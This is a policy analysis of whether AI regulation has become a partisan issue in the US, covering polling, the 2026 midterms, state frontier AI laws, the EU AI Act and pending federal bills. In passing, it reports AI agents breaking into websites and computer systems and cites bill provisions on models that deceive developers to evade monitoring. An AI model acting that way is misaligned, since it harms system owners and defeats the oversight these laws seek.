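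Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee, announced a new version in April 2024. This time Republican leaders in the House objected, and civil rights groups turned against the bill after its sponsors removed protections against discrimination. In June, the committee cancelled its meeting on the bill minutes before it was due to start. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) attributes the failure of such bills to disagreements over preemption and liability, despite support from both parties for some kind of federal law. Those disagreements are partly partisan, since Republicans tend to favour preemption and Democrats tend to favour letting individuals sue. But the vote of 53 to 2 shows that the parties could trade one for the other. Leaders of each party then stopped a bill that senior members of their own party had negotiated.

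**Genetic discrimination.** Representative Louise Slaughter, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill in 1995 to stop health insurers from using people's genetic information against them. A later version also covered employers. It passed the Senate by 95 to 0 in 2003 and by 98 to 0 in 2005, and President George W. Bush supported it. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce warned of needless lawsuits, and the Republican leaders and committee chairs who controlled the House schedule did not bring the bill to a vote either time.

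After Democrats took control of the House, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act passed there in April 2007 by 420 to 3. Republican senator Tom Coburn then delayed it for another year with a hold. The final votes in 2008 were 95 to 0 in the Senate and 414 to 1 in the House. Party control of the House clearly affected the timing, even though the parties hardly disagreed when they voted. A few people in charge of the schedule had blocked a bill that nearly everyone else would have supported. The law left out life, disability and long-term care insurance.

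### Net neutrality

Party division can also leave a technology with rules that keep changing. Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should not block, slow down or charge extra for particular websites. Congress has never passed a law settling the issue, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has had to rely on older statutes that contain little about the internet. The president's party normally has a three-to-two majority on the commission, and all four decisions below passed by that margin.

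| Year | FCC majority | Decision | In court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Democratic | Adopted rules | Mostly struck down, 2014 |
| 2015 | Democratic | Adopted stronger rules | Upheld, 2016 |
| 2017 | Republican | Repealed them | Mostly upheld, 2019 |
| 2024 | Democratic | Restored them | Struck down, January 2025 |

Each chamber of Congress has voted once to restore the 2015 rules, but in different Congresses. The Senate did so in May 2018 by 52 to 47, with three Republicans in favour, but the House did not vote on the measure. The House passed a bill in April 2019 by 232 to 190, with one Republican in favour, but the Senate did not take it up.

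The courts added to the instability, but a 2025 ruling may have ended it. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The next year an appeals court, no longer expected to defer to the FCC, ruled that the agency had no power to impose the net neutrality rules, so a future Democratic majority on the commission cannot easily restore them. Some states had meanwhile acted on their own, and California's 2018 net neutrality law survived the industry's challenge and remains in force.

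### Telling party division from other obstacles

The time a bill takes to pass is weak evidence of what delayed it. The genetic discrimination law passed thirteen years after it was first introduced, and the Inflation Reduction Act passed thirteen years after the House climate vote of 2009. A handful of gatekeepers held up the first, while Democrats lacked the seats to pass the second without Republicans. A more useful test is whether a bill would have had the votes if leaders had called it up. The genetic discrimination bill had them, and the 2022 privacy bill probably had them in the House. The climate bill did not have them in the Senate, in large part because it lacked Republican support.

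Sponsors blocked by a gatekeeper can wait for a new chair, satisfy the objecting industry or attach their text to a must-pass bill. These options don't help much against a united minority party, which will fight over the must-pass bill too if it cares enough. The majority then has to drop what the minority objects to, settle for what reconciliation allows, or win more seats. Disputes over social media have involved both kinds of obstacle. The parties wanted opposite things on the removal of posts, while child safety bills stalled mostly between the two chambers.

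A narrower law is not a reliable sign of party division either. Reconciliation kept emission limits out of the climate law, but the genetic discrimination law also has large gaps, and hardly anyone voted against it.

Repeated reversal is more distinctive of a party divide than failure to pass a law. Industry lobbying, a crowded schedule or a dispute over preemption can also keep a law from passing, but they rarely give the next government a reason to repeal it once it has passed. A party that campaigned against the law does have a reason to repeal it. The genetic discrimination law has stayed in force through four changes of party in the White House, whereas federal net neutrality rules, US participation in the Paris Agreement and stem cell research have all depended on who was president. Repeated reversals can be nearly as bad as having no law, both for companies that have to plan years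 ahead and for the people the rules are meant to protect.

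## Has AI become a party issue, and how much do voters care?

Among politicians in Washington, AI has largely become a party issue. Of those who have taken a public position, most Republicans welcome the technology and most Democrats are critical of it. Voters are much less divided. Most supporters of both parties want more regulation, and very few chose a candidate in November 2026 mainly because of AI.

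### Members of Congress

As recently as 2024, the parties worked on AI together. House leaders appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, which produced a 253-page report with 85 recommendations that all members supported. In an article published in June 2026, Anusha Mathur of the news outlet NOTUS tried to determine where every member of Congress stood on AI, using public statements and bills to sort them into generally critical, generally positive and mixed groups. Mathur usually classed members who sponsored bills to protect state AI laws as critical and those who argued for faster permits for AI infrastructure as positive.

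Mathur found enough material to classify the views on AI of 256 of the 535 members of Congress. Nearly 70% of the Republicans in that group were generally positive, and fewer than 15% were critical. Nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical, and fewer than 15% were positive. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, said that in his three years in Congress "a lot of that bipartisanship ground to a halt".

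Mathur acknowledges that the method was subjective. She emailed every member to check the classification, and 48 gave interviews or sent statements. She moved about a dozen Democrats from critical to mixed because of anxious calls from Democratic offices. One of them, Dave Min of California, had warned that unmanaged AI could bring "a revolution", then sent a statement that also praised its "tremendous innovation". Without these changes, close to 70% of the classified Democrats would have counted as critical. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to have the member listed as more positive.

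The survey also measures attitudes to AI rather than positions on regulation. A senator who wants more power lines for AI companies counts as positive but might still vote for safety testing, and none of the Republicans Mathur interviewed opposed all regulation. The percentages also leave out more than half of Congress. They amount to about 80 positive Republicans and 80 critical Democrats, or roughly 30% of all members. The rest had mixed views, went against their party or had said too little to classify, and many of them could probably still vote either way.

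Magaziner thinks President Trump's hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress". That would fit Frances Lee's finding that senators split by party more often once a president takes a side. Vince Fong, a California Republican, told NOTUS that the president was the strongest voice for American leadership in AI, so at least some Republicans were following his lead. Trump has since ordered some additional oversight of AI companies, so his position is less clear than it was in 2025.

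### Before Trump took a side

Democrats and Republicans differed on AI before either party had a settled position on it. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, examined more than 1,700 individual votes from 32 roll calls in state legislatures from 2019 to 2022. Democrats and liberals were more likely to support bills that protected consumers from AI. Votes on the other bills, which mostly promoted economic development, followed no clear party pattern. States under Democratic control were also more likely to adopt AI policies of any kind. The parties' old disagreement about regulating business had carried over to AI policies that regulated business, much as Jacobson and colleagues found in the same years.

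Evidence from local officials counts against the idea that attention divides the parties. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and public attention to AI surged. Support for government regulation rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, which halved the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16.

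Democrats' support for regulation had less room to rise, which explains some of the narrowing. Two surveys also cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of other events that year, and local officials face less pressure from party leaders than members of Congress do. Still, attention rose steeply and Republicans became more willing to regulate. Congress divided later, after a president had taken a position, although attention was still rising then.

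### Disagreements inside the parties

Some Republicans are among the AI industry's harshest critics. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is the best known, and in 2025 nearly every Republican senator voted against a House Republican plan to block most state AI laws for ten years. Data centres, the large buildings that house the computers running AI models, divide the party further. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, became more sceptical of data centres before he lost his seat in November. Christian Britschgi suggests in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) that Trump was perhaps the only national politician still praising data centres.

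Democrats disagree about how far to go in restricting AI. Curi (2026) reports in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that Abdul El-Sayed, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, wanted a cabinet-level AI agency and a ban on superintelligence. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, told a Newsweek panel after the election that a nationwide ban on data centres would be a mistake because some places want the development. Others worry about losing to China or about the industry's campaign money.

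Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society told NOTUS that Democrats had obvious reasons to turn against AI: it threatens union members' jobs, its data centres may add to climate change, and its executives have visibly aligned themselves with Trump. But the calls to Mathur suggest that many Democrats did not want to be known for opposing AI, whereas hardly any Republicans minded being known for supporting it. Republican support for AI was therefore firmer in mid-2026 than Democratic opposition to it.

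### What voters think

A few years ago, Republican voters were more worried about AI than Democrats. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the share of Democrats in Pew surveys who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 51% in June 2025, while the Republican share fell nine points after 2023. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* shows a similar shift in trust between 2024 and February 2026. The latest figures in the table come from *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, published in October.

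| View | Date | Republicans | Democrats | Democrats minus Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023 | 59% | 46% | −13 | Anderson and Bishop |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | June 2025 | 50% | 51% | +1 | Anderson and Bishop |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% | −1 | Pew Research Center |
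| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | Feb 2026 | 53% | 65% | +12 | Pew Research Center |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI well | 2024 | 70% | 54% | −16 | Pew Research Center |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI well | Feb 2026 | 61% | 74% | +13 | Pew Research Center |
| More anxious than hopeful about AI | Oct 2026 | 34% | 46% | +12 | Navigator Research |
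| Want more regulation of AI | Oct 2026 | 61% | 74% | +13 | Navigator Research |

On each question asked at two dates, Democrats became more negative and Republicans less negative. The reversal in confidence in government probably has more to do with who was president than with AI. Democrats had more confidence in federal regulation under Joe Biden, and Republicans had more under Donald Trump. The change in views of companies is harder to explain that way, since the companies were mostly the same. Voters may have noticed which party the industry's leaders had moved towards.

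Polling on particular companies supports the same conclusion. In the Axios Harris poll of May 2026, OpenAI's reputation was 12 points better among Republicans than among Democrats, up from one point in 2024 (The Washington Times, 2026). The reputations of Nvidia, Meta and X had also shifted toward Republicans. Anthropic, in the poll for the first time, had a gap of only one point. Earlier in the year, the administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Perhaps most people had not followed this dispute with a Republican president, which might otherwise have hurt the company's reputation among Republicans and helped it among Democrats.

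The newspaper exaggerates when it says Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies. In the same poll, 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans.

Polls by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found worries about AI that both parties seem to share. Concern about AI's environmental effects grew in the year to September 2026, and PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) presented this as a point of agreement. In October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

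The party gap on AI, at 12 or 13 points, is smaller than most recent gaps on nuclear power and far smaller than the gap on wind energy. On AI, unlike wind, most Republicans and most Democrats also agree on the basic question, which is whether the country needs more rules.

### What "more regulation" leaves out

Navigator's question doesn't specify who would regulate AI, what the rules would cover or what they might cost. One voter may want an independent agency to test powerful models before release, while another may want the Trump administration to keep chatbots away from children. Both could say they want more regulation, yet each might oppose a bill the other supports.

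Americans would have trouble agreeing on who should regulate AI. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, but only 36% of Democrats did. Anderson and Bishop report nearly the reverse for the European Union, which 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted. When Navigator Research let people pick up to three bodies they trusted most to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts from outside government and the industry, and 33% chose a new federal agency. AI companies and an international body got 21% each. A bill has to name a regulator, and that choice may lose it some supporters.

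Most voters in both parties (81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats) distrust China's ability to regulate AI. But that agreement does not settle whether American companies need tighter rules. Republicans in Congress often argue that regulation would help China win the race to build better AI. Andy Barr of Kentucky, for example, called AI "a China issue". Voters who want more regulation in general may change their minds when a politician they trust tells them that a bill would help China. The usual poll question doesn't test for this effect.

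In Hatz and colleagues' survey of local officials, too, Republicans and Democrats had similar expectations of AI's effects, but Democrats were more likely to support most of the specific policies listed. Jacobson and colleagues' worry about a pseudo-consensus therefore applies to voters as well as legislators.

There is still some evidence of real agreement, though. Only 12% of Americans told Navigator they wanted less regulation. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* describes a September 2026 survey that gave 1,074 likely voters the explicit alternative of having the government stay out of the way and let the free market decide. Even so, 64% wanted the government to regulate AI and 26% preferred the free market.

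### Which party do voters trust on AI?

In September 2026, Rasmussen found that Democrats had a "significant advantage" on AI, but a New York Times/Siena poll did not. After the election, the campaign group Climate Power released a Hart Research exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026).

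The size of the lead matters because, in Jochim's study of Congress, public attention was associated with less party conflict once one party trailed by more than about 14 points on an issue. If Democrats really lead by 21 points, Republicans have a reason to compromise. But Climate Power wants Democrats to campaign on the subject, the poll did not cover the whole country, and a lead on data centres may not extend to rules for AI models. The September polls also conflict, so it is too early to assume that Republicans are far enough behind for Jochim's finding to apply.

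### How much voters care

Estimates of how many voters care about AI range from 1% to 56%. Most of the difference comes from how many issues the question allowed people to name.

| Question | Share choosing AI or data centres | Source |
|---|---|---|
| What drove your vote? (Cygnal, after the election) | 1% | Mills |
| What is the most important issue facing the country? (NBC News, October) | 3% | Reason |
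| Which five issues should the president and Congress focus on? (October) | 21% | Navigator Research |
| Was it a crucial or major factor in your vote for Congress? (post-election report) | 56% | Hiscott and Hendrycks |

Cygnal is a Republican firm, but its 1% is close to the NBC figure. The 56% figure is compatible with this because people can call many things major factors. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, point out that more people cited government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. By the most-important-problem measure that Jochim used, AI is still a minor concern.

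AI is quickly becoming a higher priority for Americans, however. In December 2025 only 7% put AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress. Navigator Research found 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, about as many as chose crime or taxes. Inflation was far ahead at 61%, followed by jobs and the economy at 44% and health care at 41%.

Britschgi argues that such rankings understate the issue, because people dislike data centres mainly for the threat of higher electricity bills, which many would count as a cost-of-living concern. He is probably right about some voters. But electricity bills are only one part of the cost of living, and the polls do not show how much data centres influence people's thinking about it.

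### Forty votes against data centres

Local ballot measures gave the clearest evidence of voters' views on election day. Voters in ten states decided 41 measures on data centres, and the side opposed to development won 40. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. It also cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

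Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told the Newsweek panel that there was little difference between Democratic and Republican voters in the areas that passed restrictions. Exit polls are consistent with this. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their own area and still voted for Republican candidates. Most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats, but because Democrats won so widely that year, this is weak evidence that the issue affected their votes.

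These votes are weaker evidence about AI regulation than they look. Such measures are most likely to reach the ballot where residents have already organised against a project, so the 41 places were not typical. People also objected to water and electricity use, an objection that would apply to any huge industrial building. Nuclear plants face similar local opposition, although general support for nuclear power is high. Brent Buchanan, who runs Cygnal, did hear wider fears in focus groups, where some people called the buildings "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. But a vote against a building does not show what someone thinks about testing or licensing AI models.

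### What the AI industry's money bought

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI in the campaign. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to the tracker Tech Influence Watch (cited in Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

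*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries. Of this, $21.3 million was spent for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law and was running in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th District. Public First, which backed Bores, spent more on the race than its rival, but he finished second. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a vote against regulation. It was also poor evidence that money could decide the race, since the better-funded side lost.

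The networks then became cautious. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, which Sledge's interviewees attributed to the public's growing dislike of AI. Leading the Future did spend $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham in a close Senate race in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that supports AI regulation, won all six of its races. Hiscott and Hendrycks call this a striking example of success for supporters of regulation, but Republicans were losing almost everywhere, including most of those whom either network supported in the closest races.

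How the money was divided between the parties may affect their long-term positions more than who won. In 2026 the AI industry was still spending money to win support in both parties, as were Anthropic's allies, and each side's network had one arm for each party. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, told the Newsweek panel that companies would "play both sides of the aisle as much as possible" to avoid serious regulation. Funding both parties may be bad for regulation, but it also slows the sorting of donors by party.

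The advertising probably did more to divide voters. Curi notes that the two networks' advertisements mostly avoided the subject of AI. But Democratic candidates ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). For many voters, these may have been the first clear sign that one party opposed the industry.

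### Did AI decide the midterms?

AI almost certainly did not decide the 2026 U.S. midterm elections. Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Democrats took both chambers and won in places where they had not won for generations, including a Senate seat in Kansas that had last elected a Democrat in 1932. An unpopular president, high prices and a war are enough to explain a victory that broad. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects strong AI legislation to follow but agrees that AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures.

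The strongest evidence for the opposite view comes from particular states. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken hard lines on data centres. Sherrod Brown won his Senate race in Ohio after making data centres central to his campaign and calling his opponent "the face of data centers".

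Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not, according to figures that Reason cites. Britschgi attributes this to Republicans having turned against data centres too, so that the issue no longer set the candidates apart. Another possibility is that Democrats used the message most in difficult races. Either way, the figures don't suggest that it won many votes. Politicians may still believe that it did, and several Democrats mentioned AI in their victory speeches.

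### How far has the coding gone?

AI is already largely a party issue in Congress. Members of the two parties describe each other's positions in much the same terms, and most who have a public record on AI side with their own party. But party loyalty does not yet decide every vote. Congress passed the Take It Down Act almost without opposition, and Republican senators rejected their own party's plan to block state AI laws.

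Supporters of the two parties have moved apart in how much they trust AI companies and the government's competence, but they have not taken opposite sides on whether to regulate AI. Polls conflict about which party has the advantage on the issue, and it is hard to argue that most voters know where the parties stand.

This resembles the early stage of the realignment over race, when the Senate had begun to change but voters could not yet reliably tell the parties apart. AI could follow the same course by the 2028 presidential election, especially if the candidates campaign on it. But Carmines and Stimson found that most issues never get that far, and AI matters much less to voters now than race did then. Republican leaders would also have to change the minds of the 61% of their own voters who want more regulation.

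The students in Geoffrey Cohen's study readily followed their party, but they were judging an invented plan. Republican voters would be hearing about a technology that many of them use and some see as a threat to their jobs. In October 2026, their support for more regulation was still well above half. If it fell below half while Democratic support held steady, that would be good evidence that the party divide over AI had spread from Congress to the public.

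## Which frontier AI rules have passed, and what could pass in 2027?

By early December 2026, three states had passed general laws on frontier AI, but Congress had not. Presidents had issued orders and collected promises from companies. The Congress that meets in January 2027 has a better chance of passing a law, because Democrats will control the schedule in both chambers. A bill will still need votes from at least four Republican senators, and either President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

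### Presidential orders and the fight over state laws

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. No company had publicly reported using that much computing at the time. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. The bipartisan House task force reported in December 2024, but Congress did not turn its recommendations into a law on frontier models.

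Republican leaders then tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money so that it could pass through reconciliation. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican behind the Kids Online Safety Act, negotiated a five-year version with him and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it.

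The Senate's support for state AI laws was weaker than that vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once he knew he would lose, and others probably did the same. But the ban failed because several Republicans had refused to support it, and many Republican governors and state attorneys general had also opposed it. The vote is good evidence that Congress will not displace state laws without putting federal rules in their place.

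Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn, through the annual defence bill, and failed. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funds from states whose laws his administration considered burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so companies still have to obey these laws unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

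Trump later accepted some oversight, as long as it was voluntary. In June 2026 he ordered federal agencies to offer companies optional reviews of their new frontier models. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters ("Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", December 2026). Breaking these promises may embarrass a company, but it is not illegal.

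### California, New York and Illinois

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill that his own party had passed. He signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. The state Senate gave final approval by 29 to 8. The chamber had 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans, so the vote was probably close to party lines.

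New York's RAISE Act had much more Republican support. It passed the state Senate by 58 to 1 and the Assembly by 119 to 22 in June 2025. At least 17 Republicans must have voted for it in the Senate, and at least 16 in the Assembly, where Democrats held 103 of the 150 seats. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it that December after getting the legislature's leaders to agree to weaken it. The original bill would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the final version was closer to California's law.

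The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that it applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026) calls it the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

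Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship in all three states, and bills needed only a simple majority to pass. Party division therefore could not have stopped these laws, and their passage is weak evidence of what could get 60 votes in the US Senate. The main obstacles were Democratic governors, who vetoed one bill and weakened another.

All three laws passed before AI rose sharply among voters' priorities in the autumn of 2026. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had already made AI famous, and the companies lobbied heavily on the California and New York bills. When the laws passed, legislators and the industry were paying close attention, but few voters were.

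### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT. The proposal focused on particular uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. Legislators wrote most of the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT had made such models famous. The European Parliament approved the act by 523 to 46 in March 2024.

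Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. American companies must comply if they offer their models in the EU.

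In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the act's rules for high-risk uses, which were due to apply in August 2026. Technical standards were late, and companies and several governments worried about European competitiveness. In 2026 the EU agreed to delay most of these rules until December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery until August 2028. The dates for the duties on developers of the most capable models did not change.

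Europe legislated both before and after public attention to AI rose. Its parties never divided over AI as American parties have, and no single official could veto the AI Act. The later delays show that industry pressure and slow preparation can weaken a law even when it has wide political support. Even so, delaying rules leaves more in place than revoking them, as Trump did with Biden's executive order on AI.

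### Why September's alarm produced no federal law

In early September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten human survival. AI agents had also been breaking into public websites and computer systems. Basu (2026) reports in *Washington's AI paralysis* that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google were among those calling for slower development, which industries very rarely do.

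Members of both parties responded. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, describes Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressing for a vote on their bill for a federal testing programme. They wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran to require a "kill switch" that lets a person shut down an AI system. John Thune, then the Republican majority leader in the Senate, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a narrower plan to require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them.

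Most of these proposals predated the alarm, which fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their bill a year earlier. But the House was about to leave for a six-week recess lasting until after the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that it would not act before then. He told NBC that he would call members back for a vote "if we had the solution", but suggested a summit with Trump and the heads of the AI companies first.

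Trump was more dismissive, posting on 14 September that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX" and comparing it to the investigations and impeachments he had faced. His ally David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, argued that companies worried about the pace could slow down by themselves. But some of those companies wanted a law because a company that slows down alone may lose to one that doesn't.

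Democrats could not agree on a bill either. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violators. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a select committee with the power to demand evidence, and Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to open its models to federal safety reviews. In *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, Nix (2026) found little agreement in late September on what Congress should do.

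Lack of time may explain more than any of these disagreements. The warnings came about eight weeks before the election, and the House was away for six of them. Even after the *Exxon Valdez* disaster, Congress took well over a year to pass the Oil Pollution Act. That Congress didn't pass an AI law in eight weeks is therefore weak evidence that party division made one impossible. It is better evidence about leadership, since a Speaker who wanted a vote could have kept the House in session.

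The alarm did not simply push the parties further apart. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, said that a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had convinced him "we must slow down development". Trump signed the accord with the companies two weeks after calling the danger a hoax.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill began as a larger draft, released in June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. It also covered cybersecurity, research and jobs. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) gives its length as 269 pages. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft could have displaced three state laws on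 frontier developers.

According to DLA Piper, a House Democratic commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) also reports opposition from industry, labour and civil society groups. On 23 July the sponsors introduced a shorter bill that covers only frontier models and has three sponsors from each party.

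The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and give larger companies more duties. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model no later than its release, and tell the Commerce Department about any critical safety incident within 72 hours. These incidents include the theft of a model, loss of control over it, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring.

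A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual independent audit. Because the bill counts spending as well as revenue, it could cover a well-funded start-up that sells very little, which the state laws might not cover because they use revenue.

The strictest rules would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These companies would have to hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company's safety measures were adequate, including for models used only internally, and report to the company and the government at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier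 would have another seven days to decide whether the plan was adequate.

The test for "good enough" is fairly loose. A company passes if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree, because nobody can reliably estimate either the benefits or the risk. Companies would also choose and pay their own verifiers, though the bill requires each verifier to show that it is independent of the industry.

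The bill would enforce some of its rules more strongly than others. A company could owe up to $1 million a day for breaking its own published framework or for keeping information from its verifier. But the fines in the section on verification do not cover a company that reports a plan its verifier considers inadequate. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order would take effect as soon as the company received it, and could stop the company from developing, using or selling the model.

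### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have the government test models through a new programme in the Department of Energy, which already runs the laboratories that maintain America's nuclear weapons. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and hand over information on request before they could release a model. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within about a year.

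| | FRONTIER Act | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests or assesses | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest companies | Department of Energy |
| Condition for release | Publish a report on the model | Take part in the testing programme |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million a day | At least $1 million a day |
| Power to stop a model | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | No release without taking part |
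| State laws | One national standard for catastrophic risk | No preemption |

Neither bill requires a company to pass a safety test before it releases a model. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes closer, because it would let officials examine the model first, and their findings could embarrass a company into delaying the release.

Preemption is the most important difference politically. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) promises a "uniform national standard" for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk, which are the main subjects of the three state laws. Under the bill, state attorneys general who opt in could receive companies' reports and sue over violations. In effect, the bill would replace the state laws with similar federal duties and add the verifiers and emergency orders.

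This proposal would give Democrats something in return for giving up state AI laws, unlike the ban on those laws that the Senate rejected in 2025, but its value depends on who runs the Commerce Department. An official chosen by the Commerce Secretary would write the rules and license the verifiers, and the Secretary would decide on emergency orders. Both would be Trump's appointees until January 2029. Democrats would lose state laws that are already in force or soon will be, in exchange for powers that an administration opposed to regulation might not use.

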